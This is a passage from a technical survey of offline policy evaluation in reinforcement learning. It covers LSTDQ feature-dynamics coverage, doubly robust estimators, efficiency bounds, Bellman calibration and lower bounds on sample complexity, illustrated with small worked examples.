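The second bound omits the factor $d$ because only the error in the single direction $\phi_0$ matters. The first bound holds for all starting distributions at once, so it must control the error in every direction. For the same reason, it extends to a bound on the whole Q-function, with coverage averaged over starting pairs. In the second bound, the matrix $\hat A$ depends on the same random next states as the noise, so the proof first replaces $\hat A$ with $A$. That step needs a minimum sample size and leaves a remainder of order $n^{-3/4}$, and both can depend on $\sigma_{\min}(A)$.

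Amortila and colleagues can remove $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ from the bound by minimising the length of $\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(\hat A\theta-\hat b)$ over coefficients of bounded size. This amounts to minimising the corrected squared loss under the same limit. The bound then contains $d$ and the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ instead.

Unlike the general bound for the corrected squared error, none of these results assumes Bellman completeness. With linear functions, the $\log|F|$ in that bound becomes roughly $d$, so the newer analysis gives the same estimator a better leading term under a weaker assumption. It is an open question whether nonlinear classes also allow a leading term without $\log|F|$.

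### Occupancy in a compressed process

The formula for $C_\phi$ is hard to interpret as it stands. Define the matrix $M=(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}})^\top$, which is the best linear predictor of the next features from the current ones. Then $A=\Sigma(I-\gamma M^\top)$, and

$$C_\phi=m^\top\Sigma^{-1}m,\qquad m=(1-\gamma)(I-\gamma M)^{-1}\phi_0.$$

If all eigenvalues of $M$ are smaller than $1/\gamma$ in absolute value, the inverse expands into a series and

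$$m=(1-\gamma)\big(\phi_0+\gamma M\phi_0+\gamma^2M^2\phi_0+\cdots\big).$$

This has the form of an occupancy. It is the discounted average of a sequence that begins with the average starting features and that the linear predictor moves forward one step at a time. $C_\phi$ measures how well the logged features cover this average. Parr and colleagues had shown in 2008 that LSTD computes the exact value in this compressed linear system, and the new step is to derive coverage from the same system.

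The compressed system can be a poor model of the real process. With the single feature $Q^\pi$ in the three-state example, the target policy's average feature alternates between 0.5 and 1. The predictor multiplies the feature by $22/31\approx0.71$ at each step, giving 0.5, 0.35, 0.25 and so on. The discounted average of this sequence is $31/80\approx0.39$, while the true one is 2/3. The estimate is still right because the best linear prediction of the reward, $\tfrac{20}{31}\phi$, is also wrong and the two errors cancel. The result is $\tfrac{20}{31}\cdot\tfrac{31}{80}=\tfrac14$, the correct average reward under $d^\pi$.

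In three special cases $C_\phi$ turns into something familiar.

With one indicator feature per state-action pair, $M$ contains the true transition probabilities, $m$ is the occupancy $d^\pi$, and $C_\phi$ equals $C_2$, the second moment of the occupancy ratio. In the example, both equal 37/18.

State aggregation puts states into groups and uses one indicator per group and action. The compressed system is then a proper Markov process on the groups, whose transitions mix those of the members in the proportions in which the members occur in the log. $C_\phi$ is the second moment of that process's occupancy divided by the groups' frequencies. The same holds for groups of state-action pairs. In the example, $(x,b)$ and $v$ both have the value 1/4, so merging them keeps $Q^\pi$ in the class. The merged group leads to $(x,a)$ half the time, to $u$ with probability 1/8 and back to itself with probability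 3/8. The compressed occupancies are 0.65 for $(x,a)$, 0.25 for $u$ and 0.1 for the group, and

$$C_\phi=\frac{0.65^2}{0.25}+\frac{0.25^2}{0.25}+\frac{0.1^2}{0.5}=1.96.$$

The true occupancy of the group is 1/12. The compressed process visits it more often because $(x,b)$, which the target policy never takes, contributes half of its transitions.

Under Bellman completeness, the linear prediction of the next features is exact, so $m$ is the target policy's true average feature vector and $C_\phi$ becomes the usual linear coefficient $\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\phi]^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\phi]$.

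Without completeness the usual coefficient isn't valid. The class spanned by the single feature $Q^\pi$ isn't complete, because the look-ahead of the zero function is the reward, which is not a multiple of $Q^\pi$. The usual coefficient would be $(2/3)^2\cdot\tfrac{64}{31}\approx0.918$, about three times $C_\phi$, which is too pessimistic. It can also be far too optimistic. In the two-state example, if the process starts in the first state and 30% of the records come from there, the usual coefficient is 1.16, which suggests excellent coverage, while $C_\phi$ is about 19. If a third of the records come from the first state, $A$ is zero and $C_\phi$ is infinite, but the usual coefficient is only 1.2.

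The compressed system also leads to a new condition for good coverage. Suppose some combination of the features is constant and the eigenvalue condition on $M$ holds. If the logged pairs, their successors under the target policy and the starting pairs all have the same average features, then $C_\phi\le1$. This condition involves only averages, while earlier ones involved whole distributions or second moments.

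### Weights that are not the occupancy ratio

The linear solution of minimax weight learning is

$$w^\star(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\phi_0^\top A^{-1}\phi(s,a)$$

when the log is unlimited. It generally isn't the occupancy ratio, but it satisfies the balance condition for every function in the class, since $\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[w^\star(\phi-\gamma\phi')^\top]=(1-\gamma)\phi_0^\top A^{-1}A=(1-\gamma)\phi_0^\top$. The error of a weight function is its violation of the balance condition at $Q^\pi$, so if $Q^\pi$ is in the class, the error is zero. The second moment is

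$$\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[(w^\star)^2]=(1-\gamma)^2\,\phi_0^\top A^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[\phi\phi^\top]\,A^{-\top}\phi_0=C_\phi.$$

Feature-dynamics coverage is therefore the same kind of number as $C_2$, with $w^\star$ in place of $w^\pi$. The same substitution explains why LSTDQ needs no assumption about the ratio. A min-max method needs its class to contain *some* weight function that satisfies the balance condition for all candidates. Since $w^\star$ is linear in the features, the class contains it whenever $A$ is invertible.

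For the three-state example, the weights from three sets of features are:

| | Indicator for each pair | $(x,b)$ and $v$ merged | One feature, $Q^\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at $(x,a)$ | 8/3 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Weight at $(x,b)$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Weight at $u$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight at $v$ | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second moment, $C_\phi$ | 2.06 | 1.96 | 0.31 |
| Estimate of $J(\pi)$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
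| Leading variance, times $n$ | 0.333 | 0.319 | 0.009 |

The weights in the last column are very different from the occupancy ratio. They don't average 1, so their second moment can be below 1. The last row is $\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[(w^\star)^2\varepsilon^2]/(1-\gamma)^2$, and it falls by a factor of about 36 from the first column to the last. All of that reduction comes from assuming that $Q^\pi$ is known up to a constant factor, which leaves only one number to learn.

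Like the constant weights in the discussion of minimax weight learning, the weights in the last column don't transfer to other rewards. If $v$ had a reward of 1 and $u$ had a reward of 0, they would give 0.1 instead of 1/6.

Weights can be negative. In the two-state example with uniform data and a start in the first state, $w^\star$ is −0.5 in the first state and −1 in the second. The estimate is $10\cdot\tfrac12(0.4-0.2)=1$, which is correct. The eigenvalue of $M$ is 1.2 here, which exceeds $1/\gamma$, so the series for $m$ diverges and $m$ can no longer be interpreted as an occupancy. The formula still gives $C_\phi=0.625$. Methods that force their weights to be non-negative, as a true ratio must be, would exclude this solution.

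Amortila and colleagues credit the idea to *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions* (Zhang and Jiang, 2024), which uses it for processes with hidden states. In these processes, treating the whole history as the state brings back the exponentially growing trajectory weights. Zhang and Jiang observed that the weights only have to turn the behaviour policy's *average* belief about the hidden state into the target policy's. Many weight functions on histories do this, and one that is linear in the beliefs has the same structure as $w^\star$. Its second moment is at most 1 when the two policies are equal, and matches that of the ordinary ratio over hidden states when each history reveals the hidden state.

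### When the system is singular

Perdomo, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2022), in *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation*, asked exactly when LSTD and linear fitted iteration succeed, assuming only that $Q^\pi$ is linear in the features. Their answer uses the whitened matrix $K=\gamma\Sigma^{-1/2}\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}}\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which doesn't depend on the units of the features. Fitted iteration needs every eigenvalue of $K$ to be below 1 in absolute value. If one is larger, even a small error in the estimated rewards grows exponentially with the number of rounds. LSTD needs only that $I-K$ be invertible, which is strictly weaker. Its average error on the data, $\mathbb{E}_{d^D}|\hat Q-Q^\pi|$, is then of order

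$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{\min}(I-K)^2}\sqrt{\frac{d\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

up to factors from ordinary regression.

This covers several conditions that earlier papers had analysed separately, including Bellman completeness and data close to the target policy's long-run distribution. It can also be much better than a bound in terms of the horizon. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a state that gives a reward and repeats with probability $p$, and otherwise leads permanently to a state with no reward. If the only feature equals 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and all the data come from the first state, then $I-K$ is $1-p\gamma$. For $p=0.7$ its inverse stays below 4 at every discount factor, whereas $1/(1-\gamma)$ grows without bound as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

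Amortila and colleagues prove that

$$\sqrt{C_\phi}\le(1-\gamma)\,\frac{\sqrt{\phi_0^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi_0}}{\sigma_{\min}(I-K)},$$

so feature-dynamics coverage is never worse than the factor that the analysis of Perdomo and colleagues implies for $J(\pi)$. With a single feature the two sides are equal. With more features the gap has no limit. Return to the process with two unrelated parts, and suppose that $I-K$ is $\epsilon$ in the direction of the first feature and 1 in that of the second. The right side grows like $1/\epsilon$, while $C_\phi$ doesn't depend on $\epsilon$ at all, because the process starts in the second part. The comparison is a little unfair to the older result, which aims to recover the Q-function over the whole data distribution, and for that purpose the first part does matter.

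Perdomo and colleagues also prove that $I-K$ must be invertible for a broad class of methods to work. If it is singular, one can change the rewards so that $\Sigma$, $\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}}$ and $b$ stay the same but the Q-function is different and still linear in the features. A method that uses the log only through these averages returns the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them, however much data it has.

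The two-state process shows this too. Perdomo and colleagues use it to separate LSTD from fitted iteration. They state that $I-K$ is invertible for every mixture of the two states, but there is one exception. Their separation still holds because it uses a different mixture. At $\gamma=0.9$, if a share $p$ of the records comes from the first state, $A=0.4-1.2p$, which is zero at $p=\tfrac13$. At that mixture, $b$ is zero both when the rewards are −0.8 and 0.2, where the correct coefficient is 1, and when all rewards are zero, where it is 0, so LSTDQ can't distinguish the two cases.

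Anyone who looked at the records could, since their rewards differ. The one-sample squared Bellman loss does so automatically. Besides the averages that LSTDQ uses, it uses the second moments of the next features and the products of next features and rewards, and it has no bias here because the transitions are deterministic. Its residuals are $0.8(1-\theta)$ in the first state and $0.2(\theta-1)$ in the second, so its minimum is at $\theta=1$. The matrix in this example is therefore singular because of the averages that LSTDQ uses, not because the log lacks information, although there are other problems with a realizable linear class where every estimator fails.

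## Combining a ratio with a value function

With linear features, LSTDQ gives the same estimate from either a value function or weights. With other function classes, a fitted value function and a fitted ratio usually give different estimates. Doubly robust estimators use one function to correct errors in the other. Jiang and Li (2016) added a value function to trajectory weights. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, use the occupancy ratio instead and call the method double reinforcement learning.

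### Correcting the value estimate

Given a fitted value function $\hat f$ and a fitted ratio $\hat w$, the estimate is

$$\hat J=J_{\hat f}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat w(s_i,a_i)\big(r_i+\gamma\hat f(s'_i,\pi)-\hat f(s_i,a_i)\big).$$

The first term is the estimate from the value function alone. The second term estimates the error in the first, using the value-error identity with $\hat w$ in place of the true ratio. Setting $\hat f=0$ gives the reweighted average reward, and setting $\hat w=0$ gives $J_{\hat f}$.

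A flexible function can fit the noise in its training records, which makes its residuals on those records too small. Kallus and Uehara therefore split the log in two. They fit both functions on the first half and average the correction over the second, then swap the halves and average the two results. Every record thus contributes to the correction through functions fitted on other records. With splitting, the proof holds however complex the fitted functions are, so any machine learning method works if it converges fast enough.

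The two halves of a single long trajectory aren't independent, so Kallus and Uehara cut it into four consecutive blocks and evaluate each block with functions fitted on a non-adjacent block.

### The bias is a product

Fix any $f$ and $w$ and suppose the log is unlimited. The value-error identity gives the error of $J_f$ as an average weighted by $w^\pi$, and the correction subtracts the same average weighted by $w$. What remains is

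$$\text{bias}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[(w^\pi-w)(f-Tf)\big].$$

The first factor is zero if the ratio is right, and the second is zero if the value function is right. The estimate therefore converges to $J(\pi)$ if either is right, which is what "doubly robust" means.

In the three-state example, let $f$ equal $Q^\pi$ except at $(x,a)$, where it is 0.05 too high, and let $w$ be 0.9 times the true ratio. The value function alone gives 0.55 and the reweighted rewards alone give 0.45, so each is off by 10%. The correction removes nine tenths of the value function's error, so the combined estimate is 0.505, which is off by 1%.

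In general, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the bias by

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\|w^\pi-w\|\,\|f-Tf\|,$$

where both norms are root mean squares on the data. If the first factor shrinks like $n^{-\alpha}$ and the second like $n^{-\beta}$ with $\alpha+\beta>\tfrac12$, the bias becomes negligible compared with the sampling noise, which is of order $n^{-1/2}$. Two rates slightly faster than $n^{-1/4}$ are enough. Kallus and Uehara prove that the estimator then has the same limiting distribution as if both true functions had been available, provided that both fitted functions converge and that the ratios involved are bounded. The standard deviation of the individual corrected terms, divided by $\sqrt n$, then gives a valid standard error.

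That last benefit requires both functions to converge to the correct ones. If the value function converges at the rate $n^{-1/2}$ but the ratio converges to the wrong function, the error of the estimate is still of order $n^{-1/2}$. But the bias is of the same order as the noise, so the usual confidence interval may be too narrow.

### The smallest attainable variance

With both functions right, the variance of the estimate is $1/n$ times

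$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[w^\pi(s,a)^2\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q^\pi(s,a)\big)^2\big],$$

where $V(s')=Q^\pi(s',\pi)$ is the target policy's value at $s'$. Minimax Q-function learning already attains this variance in finite processes. Kallus and Uehara show that it is the smallest attainable asymptotic variance in general state spaces too, when nothing restricts the ratio or the value function. Knowing the behaviour policy doesn't lower it, because $J(\pi)$ doesn't depend on that policy.

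Here "attainable" means attainable by a regular estimator, one whose limiting error stays the same when the process changes by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, which is too small to detect from the log. The bound does not apply to an estimator that always returns 0.5, which has zero variance and is exactly right in the example but becomes wrong when a transition probability changes.

In the example, the variance of 1/3 comes entirely from $(x,a)$, because $(x,b)$ has weight zero and the residuals at $u$ and $v$ are zero. Three estimators from the earlier sections compare as follows.

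| Estimator | Variance per record | Records for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted rewards, known ratio | 3/4 | 300 |
| Efficient estimator | 1/3 | 133 |
| LSTDQ with the single feature $Q^\pi$ | 3/320 ≈ 0.0094 | 4 |

(The four records in the last row are the asymptotic formula taken literally.)

When the ratio is known, the corrected estimate is unbiased for *any* $f$, so one can choose $f$ to cancel noise and improve on the first row. Setting $f$ to 25/34 at $(x,a)$, 97/68 at $u$ and 85/68 at $v$ reduces the variance to 1/17, far below 1/3, even though these values are wrong as a value function. However, the ratio depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so anyone who knows it exactly already has much of the information that the log is supposed to provide.

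### From Cramér–Rao bounds to a bound per transition

The Cramér–Rao bound is a lower limit on the variance of an unbiased estimator in a model with finitely many parameters. Jiang and Li derived such a bound for processes whose state is the entire history. In an appendix, they allowed different histories to lead to the same state. The cumulative trajectory weight in the bound then becomes the ratio of the two policies' probabilities of being at a given state-action pair at a given step. They assumed finitely many states and actions and a reward only at the end.

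In *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, Kallus and Uehara (2019) extended both bounds to general state and action spaces and gave estimators that attain them. The new bounds equal the old ones when those spaces are finite.

If the process also stays the same over time, every step of every trajectory is informative about the same transition probabilities. The bound is then per transition instead of per trajectory. For trajectories of 200 steps in the running example, the limits on the variance per trajectory are:

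| What the estimator may assume | Ratio in the bound | $\gamma=0.5$ | $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about dependence on the past | cumulative trajectory weight | 0.107 | grows exponentially with length |
| Markov, but possibly changing over time | ratio at each step | 0.100 | 0.88 |
| Markov and unchanging | occupancy ratio | 0.0017 | 0.084 |

The first row is also the variance of Jiang and Li's doubly robust estimator with a perfect value function. At $\gamma=0.5$, that value function reduces the variance of per-decision importance sampling from 0.39 to 0.107. At $\gamma=0.9$, the variance still grows exponentially because the estimator still uses the trajectory weights.

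Kallus and Uehara show that the last bound still holds when the transitions in a trajectory depend on one another, as long as this dependence fades fast enough. With the true Q-function, each residual has mean zero given everything before it, so residuals at different steps are uncorrelated. Reweighted rewards lack this property, and correlations between steps can increase their variance.

### Why LSTDQ can beat the bound

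LSTDQ's variance of 0.0094 is consistent with the bound because the single feature strongly restricts the Q-function. Kallus and Uehara prove more generally that fitting a correct parametric model of the Q-function with the best weights never gives a larger asymptotic variance than the unrestricted bound.

A slight change to the example shows how much error relying on the assumption can cause. Let action $a$ lead to $u$ with probability 0.76 instead of 0.75, and keep the old Q-function as the feature. With 10,000 records, about 2,500 start at $(x,a)$, and the observed frequency of $u$ among them has a standard error of about 0.009, so the change is hard to detect from the log. The true value rises to 0.5067, but the LSTDQ estimate rises only to 0.5010. Its standard error is 0.0010, so it is off by nearly six standard errors. The efficient estimator has a larger standard error, 0.0058, but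 it tracks the change in the true value.

If the single-feature assumption holds, even 0.0094 is larger than necessary, because a single record that starts in $u$ determines the coefficient exactly. Such a record has no noise, and its Bellman equation is $\tfrac54\theta=1+\tfrac14\theta$.

### Which fits are fast enough

Correct parametric models of either function converge at the rate $n^{-1/2}$, which is much faster than required. For functions of $d$ variables with $s$ bounded derivatives, the usual rate is $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$, which is faster than $n^{-1/4}$ only if $s>d/2$. This makes the requirement demanding in high dimensions. With ten variables, for example, both functions would need more than five bounded derivatives, unless one is smooth enough to make up for the other.

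Fitted Q-evaluation can achieve such rates under Bellman completeness. Van der Laan and Kallus's occupancy-weighted version can achieve them without completeness if the classes for both functions are realizable and convex and coverage is good.

A min-max estimator's Bellman error converges fast enough in the cases discussed earlier if the critic class contains multiples of every Bellman error and the critic is penalized. Without the penalty, the guaranteed rate is $n^{-1/4}$. Multiplying this by another $n^{-1/4}$ rate gives $n^{-1/2}$, which is just too slow. Because the bias formula contains $f-Tf$ and not $f-Q^\pi$, only the value function's Bellman error has to converge at a particular rate, but the value function must still converge to $Q^\pi$.

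Realizability alone can fail completely. Suppose the only critic for the value function is the true ratio. A function that is 1/2 at $(x,a)$ and 0 elsewhere then has zero weighted Bellman error and gives the correct value of 0.5. Suppose also that the only critic for the ratio is the true Q-function. Constant weights of 1 then satisfy the balance condition and also give 0.5. Combining the two, however, gives

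$$\tfrac12+2\Big(\tfrac14+\tfrac18-\tfrac18\Big)=1.$$

Combining two correct estimates has produced one that is off by 100%, because neither method recovered its true function. Including the constant weight in the value function's critic class would have ruled out this candidate. But the correction would then have been zero for any remaining candidate, so the combined estimate would have equaled the one from the value function alone.

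### Restricting or recalibrating the value function

There are many intermediate assumptions between an unrestricted Q-function and a single feature. *Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference* (van der Laan, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025) restricts the Q-function but not the rewards or transitions. It is motivated by short randomised experiments, such as a month-long test of a recommendation algorithm used to estimate its effect on customer retention over a year. Randomisation ensures that the log contains data from both algorithms, but not that it contains the states users would reach after a year with one of them. A correct restriction on the Q-function makes the estimate less sensitive to this gap.

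If the restriction is wrong, their estimator still estimates a well-defined quantity, the value given by the function in the class with the smallest weighted squared Bellman error. Its confidence intervals are valid for that quantity, which may differ from $J(\pi)$, again by a product of two approximation errors. If the restriction is right, every admissible weighting leads to $J(\pi)$, and giving less noisy records more weight attains the lower bound of the restricted model. The noise-free record from $u$ is an extreme case of a less noisy record.

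van der Laan and Bibaut (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, apply similar corrections when the log contains choices but no rewards. In their models, the logarithm of the behaviour policy's action probabilities can stand in for the reward when comparing policies.

A more modest approach is to leave the fitted value function alone and correct only its scale. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define a predictor $v$ of state values as Bellman calibrated if

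$$v(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r+\gamma v(s')\,\big|\,v(s)\big].$$

Among states with the same predicted value, the one-step look-ahead must match the prediction on average. This condition is much weaker than the Bellman equation, which requires a match in every state.

The algorithm starts from a fitted predictor and computes a one-step target for each record. It regresses the targets on the *original prediction*, using bins or a monotone function, then recomputes the targets and repeats. The targets are doubly robust, since their bias is the product of the error in the action ratio $\pi/\mu$ and the error in a one-step model. Because the regression has only one input, the calibration error shrinks at one-dimensional rates, without assuming realizability or completeness.

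If a predictor doubles every true value in the three-state example, calibration can repair it completely, because the three states still have different predictions. If a predictor instead gives $u$ and $v$ the same prediction, calibration can't separate them. The calibrated values are 2/3 for the merged group and 1/3 for $x$, so the estimate of $J(\pi)$ is 1/3 instead of 1/2. The estimate is wrong because the log contains $u$ and $v$ equally often, while the target policy reaches $u$ three times as often as $v$. The general error bound of van der Laan and Kallus covers both problems, with one term for the calibration error and another for the error of the best predictor that uses only the original prediction. More calibration data reduces only the first term. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to importance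 weights.

### Two wrong functions, or a thin log

A doubly robust estimate is correct if either the ratio or the value function is correct, but if both are slightly wrong, it is not guaranteed to be better than an estimate that uses only one of them. In the first example of this section, the value function was 0.05 too high. If the fitted ratio were three times too large, the correction would subtract 0.15 and the estimate would be 0.40, twice as far from the truth as the uncorrected estimate. Normalising the weights to average 1 would fix this error in scale, but not errors in the weights' relative sizes. For example, the bad candidate with value 1 has an average Bellman error of zero on the log, so constant weights would not correct it at all.

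Poor coverage makes the estimate less precise even when both functions are correct, because the variance contains the squared ratio. If the behaviour policy takes $a$ 10% of the time instead of 50%, the smallest attainable variance rises from 1/3 to 5/3. At 1% it is about 17, so reaching a standard error of 0.05 takes about 6,700 records.

If the behaviour policy never takes $a$, the ratio doesn't exist and the log has no records at the one pair that needs correcting. A value function can satisfy the Bellman equation at every logged pair and still have any value $c$ at $(x,a)$. No weights can correct it, so the combined estimate is $c$. Since the target policy never takes $b$, an analyst would sensibly set the weight at $(x,b)$ to zero. The residuals at $u$ and $v$ are also zero, so the reported standard error is 0.

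## Limits on what any estimator can achieve

Every guarantee so far for a general value class needed more than two basic conditions, that the class contains $Q^\pi$ and that the log covers the target policy. Fitted Q-evaluation also needed completeness, and the min-max methods also needed a second class. The two basic conditions would be enough in supervised learning, but Chen and Jiang correctly conjectured in 2019 that no algorithm can succeed under them alone in reinforcement learning.

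### Covering the features is not enough

Policy evaluation can require a number of records exponential in the horizon, even when the value function of every policy is linear in the features and the data cover every feature direction. Wang, Foster and Kakade showed this in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020) for undiscounted processes that end after $H$ steps. The features have length at most 1, and at every step their second-moment matrix on the data is the identity divided by $d$, the best possible coverage of $d$ directions. Any estimator still needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ records to estimate the value to within a constant error. In linear regression, by contrast, data that vary in every feature direction determine the coefficients, so the fitted function is accurate even at inputs absent from the data.

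In their construction with $d=8$, each level of the process has four ordinary states and one hub. Action $a$ leads from any state to the next level's hub, and action $b$ leads from an ordinary state to its counterpart one level down. The eight combinations of ordinary state and action have the unit vectors $e_1,\dots,e_8$ as features, with $e_1$ to $e_4$ for action $a$. The hub's feature is $(e_1+e_2+e_3+e_4)/2$. The log contains every ordinary state and action equally often, but never the hub.

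At the last level, each ordinary state gives a random reward of +1 or −1, with mean $r_0$. A linear function that equals $r_0$ at $e_1,\dots,e_4$ must equal $4r_0/2=2r_0$ at the hub. One level up, taking $a$ in an ordinary state leads to that hub and has value $2r_0$, so the hub at that level has value $4r_0$. The value doubles at every level. The hubs have their own rewards, which make this consistent but never appear in the log. With 20 levels and a start in the top hub, the target policy has value 0 if $r_0=0$ and 1 if $r_0=2^{-20}$. The two logs differ only in whether the mean reward at the last level is zero or about one in a million. Detecting that difference takes on the order of $4^{20}$, or about $10^{12}$, records.

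The LSTDQ system is invertible here, so the estimate eventually converges. But the linear prediction of the feature that follows a hub is twice the hub's own feature, so feature-dynamics coverage is of order $4^H$. Wang and colleagues also prove a polynomial bound when the features one step ahead are close to the logged ones, but that bound contains a product of shift factors, one per level. In this example the factor is 5 at every level after the first, so the product is exponential too.

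With an infinite horizon, even unlimited data may not be enough. Amortila, Jiang and Xie (2020) proved this with processes that have only two states, and the idea can be shown with a single feature. Suppose the first state gives zero reward and leads to the second, which gives an unknown reward $\rho$ and leads back to itself. The feature equals $\gamma$ in the first state and 1 in the second. The states' values are $\gamma\rho/(1-\gamma)$ and $\rho/(1-\gamma)$, so the class is realizable for every $\rho$. If the log contains only transitions from the first state, the mean squared feature is $\gamma^2$, which is 0.81 at $\gamma=0.9$, compared with a maximum of 1. Yet every record has zero reward and a move to the second state, so the data cannot identify $\rho$. *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) connects the two kinds of failure through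 a lower bound for the discounted setting that is exponential in the number of features and can become infinite.

### Two processes with the same log

In both examples, the log lacks states that the target policy visits, so requiring a bounded occupancy ratio would rule out both examples. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a bounded ratio isn't enough. In their construction, no policy at any step visits a state-action pair more than 16 times as often as the log does, and the value class has two members and contains the value function of every policy. With fewer than order $S^{1/3}$ records, where $S$ is the number of states, every algorithm can choose a policy that is worse than the best by a constant fraction of $1/(1-\gamma)$. They state the theorem for choosing a policy and extend it to evaluating one.

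The process starts in a fixed state, and the target policy moves from there to a random "planted" state. The planted states are a hidden, small subset of $N$ intermediate states. A planted state leads to $X$, where the reward is always 1, or to $Y$, where it is always 0. An unplanted intermediate state leads to $Z$ or $Y$. No policy can reach an unplanted state, so none can reach $Z$. The log still contains all intermediate states equally often. It also contains the start, $X$ and $Y$, but has no records that begin in $Z$.

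Here are two versions of the process:

| | Process 1 | Process 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to $X$ | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to $Z$ | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward in $Z$, never logged | 1/3 | 1 |
| Logged moves from intermediate states to $X$, $Y$, $Z$ | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Value of the target policy at $\gamma=0.9$ | 2.03 | 4.05 |

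The value is proportional to the chance that a planted state leads to $X$. In the log, an eighth of the moves from intermediate states go to $X$, but this could mean that half the states are planted and each leads to $X$ with probability 1/4, or that a quarter are planted and each does so with probability 1/2. The value functions don't help identify the planted states, because the reward in $Z$ gives planted and unplanted states the same value. This is also why two functions are enough for an exponential number of possible planted sets.

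Single-transition logs can help tell the two processes apart only when the same intermediate state appears in two records. For example, two records that start from the same state both lead to $X$ with probability 1/32 in the first process and 1/16 in the second. With $N = 10^{12}$ intermediate states, it takes a few million records to see the first few repetitions. The theorem's proof guarantees that the logs are hard to tell apart only for up to $N^{1/3}/20$ records, or 500 here. A rough count of repetitions suggests that the real threshold is closer to $\sqrt N$. Both thresholds grow without limit as $N$ increases, while the coverage number stays at 16.

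The difficulty arises because the log includes unreachable states, which Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. If the log contained only reachable states, the share of moves to $X$ would give the answer directly. Over-coverage may seem artificial, since a log usually comes from a policy that reached every state it recorded. They therefore prove a second bound for data from a mixture of policies. The construction repeatedly replaces $Z$ with another layer of planted and unplanted states, until the last unlogged reward is reachable only with exponentially small probability. The required number of records is then at least polynomial in the number of states or exponential in either the coverage number or the horizon.

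### Pooled states and whole trajectories

Even that second construction draws its data only from the first two steps of each trajectory. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed this restriction and in doing so found the coverage number that determines how hard policy evaluation is when the class is only realizable.

Suppose every function in the class gives the same values to several states, and no state appears twice in the log. An estimator then cannot distinguish those states and has to pool their records. This replaces the real process with a pooled process on groups of states, which LSTDQ implicitly uses under state aggregation. Aggregated coverage is the largest ratio of how often the target policy visits a set of groups *in the pooled process* to how often the log contains those groups with the target policy's action. It excludes sets that the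 target policy visits with probability below the desired accuracy $\epsilon$.

In the construction with planted states, the pooled process moves from the intermediate group to $Z$ with probability 3/8, although the real target policy never reaches $Z$. The log has no records from $Z$, so aggregated coverage is infinite. Jia and colleagues prove a general version by taking any process, log and grouping and building a family of evaluation problems with the same ordinary coverage, up to a constant. Ignoring logarithmic factors, every estimator needs at least order $\bar C/\epsilon$ records in this family, where $\bar C$ is the aggregated coverage.

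Ordinary and aggregated coverage can differ greatly even when the data come from a single policy. In one example, each step has three states. The target policy moves from the first state to the second and then to the third, where it stays. The behaviour policy almost always takes another action, which keeps the process in the first or second state with probability 1/2 and otherwise sends it to the third. If the class can't distinguish the first two states, their records are pooled, and most of them come from the first. Under the target policy, the pooled process can therefore stay in this group for many steps, although the real process leaves within two. With a horizon of 20, the pooled process has at least a 13% probability of still being in the group at step 10 under the target policy, compared with about 0.1% under the behaviour policy. As the horizon $H$ increases, ordinary coverage grows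 like $H^3$, while aggregated coverage grows exponentially.

In this family of problems, whole trajectories reveal the answer because they show what happened two or more steps after an action. Jia and colleagues remove this advantage by replacing each step with many copies. At each copy, the behaviour policy flips a fair coin, and on heads it takes an action that redraws the state from the data distribution for that step. With 20 such flips, only about one trajectory in a million avoids every redraw, so what comes later carries almost no information about what came before. The target policy never takes the redrawing action, so its value is unchanged. Ordinary coverage is at most of order $H^5$, but the number of trajectories needed is still exponential in $H$.

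This doesn't contradict the positive results for trajectory data in the first section. Those results assume that the class represents the value function of every policy, whereas Jia and colleagues assume it only for the target policy.

### What each additional assumption rules out

The planted-state construction is a good test of the assumptions from earlier sections, because each of them has to fail there.

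| Additional assumption | Why the construction violates it |
|---|---|
| Bellman completeness | the look-ahead of a wrong candidate differs between planted and unplanted states, so the class would need a function for every possible planted set |
| A class containing the occupancy ratio | the ratio is zero on unplanted states, so the class would need a weight for every possible planted set |
| Linear functions with an invertible LSTDQ system | the system is singular |
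| Deterministic transitions | intermediate states lead to random next states |
| Every possible next state is well represented in the log | $Z$ is missing |

With half of the $N$ states planted, there are about $2^N$ possible sets of planted states. The $\log|W|$ in the bounds for min-max methods is then about $0.69N$, so the number of records those bounds require is proportional to the number of states. The assumption that $W$ contains the ratio can hold here, but it is useful only if someone already knows roughly which states are planted.

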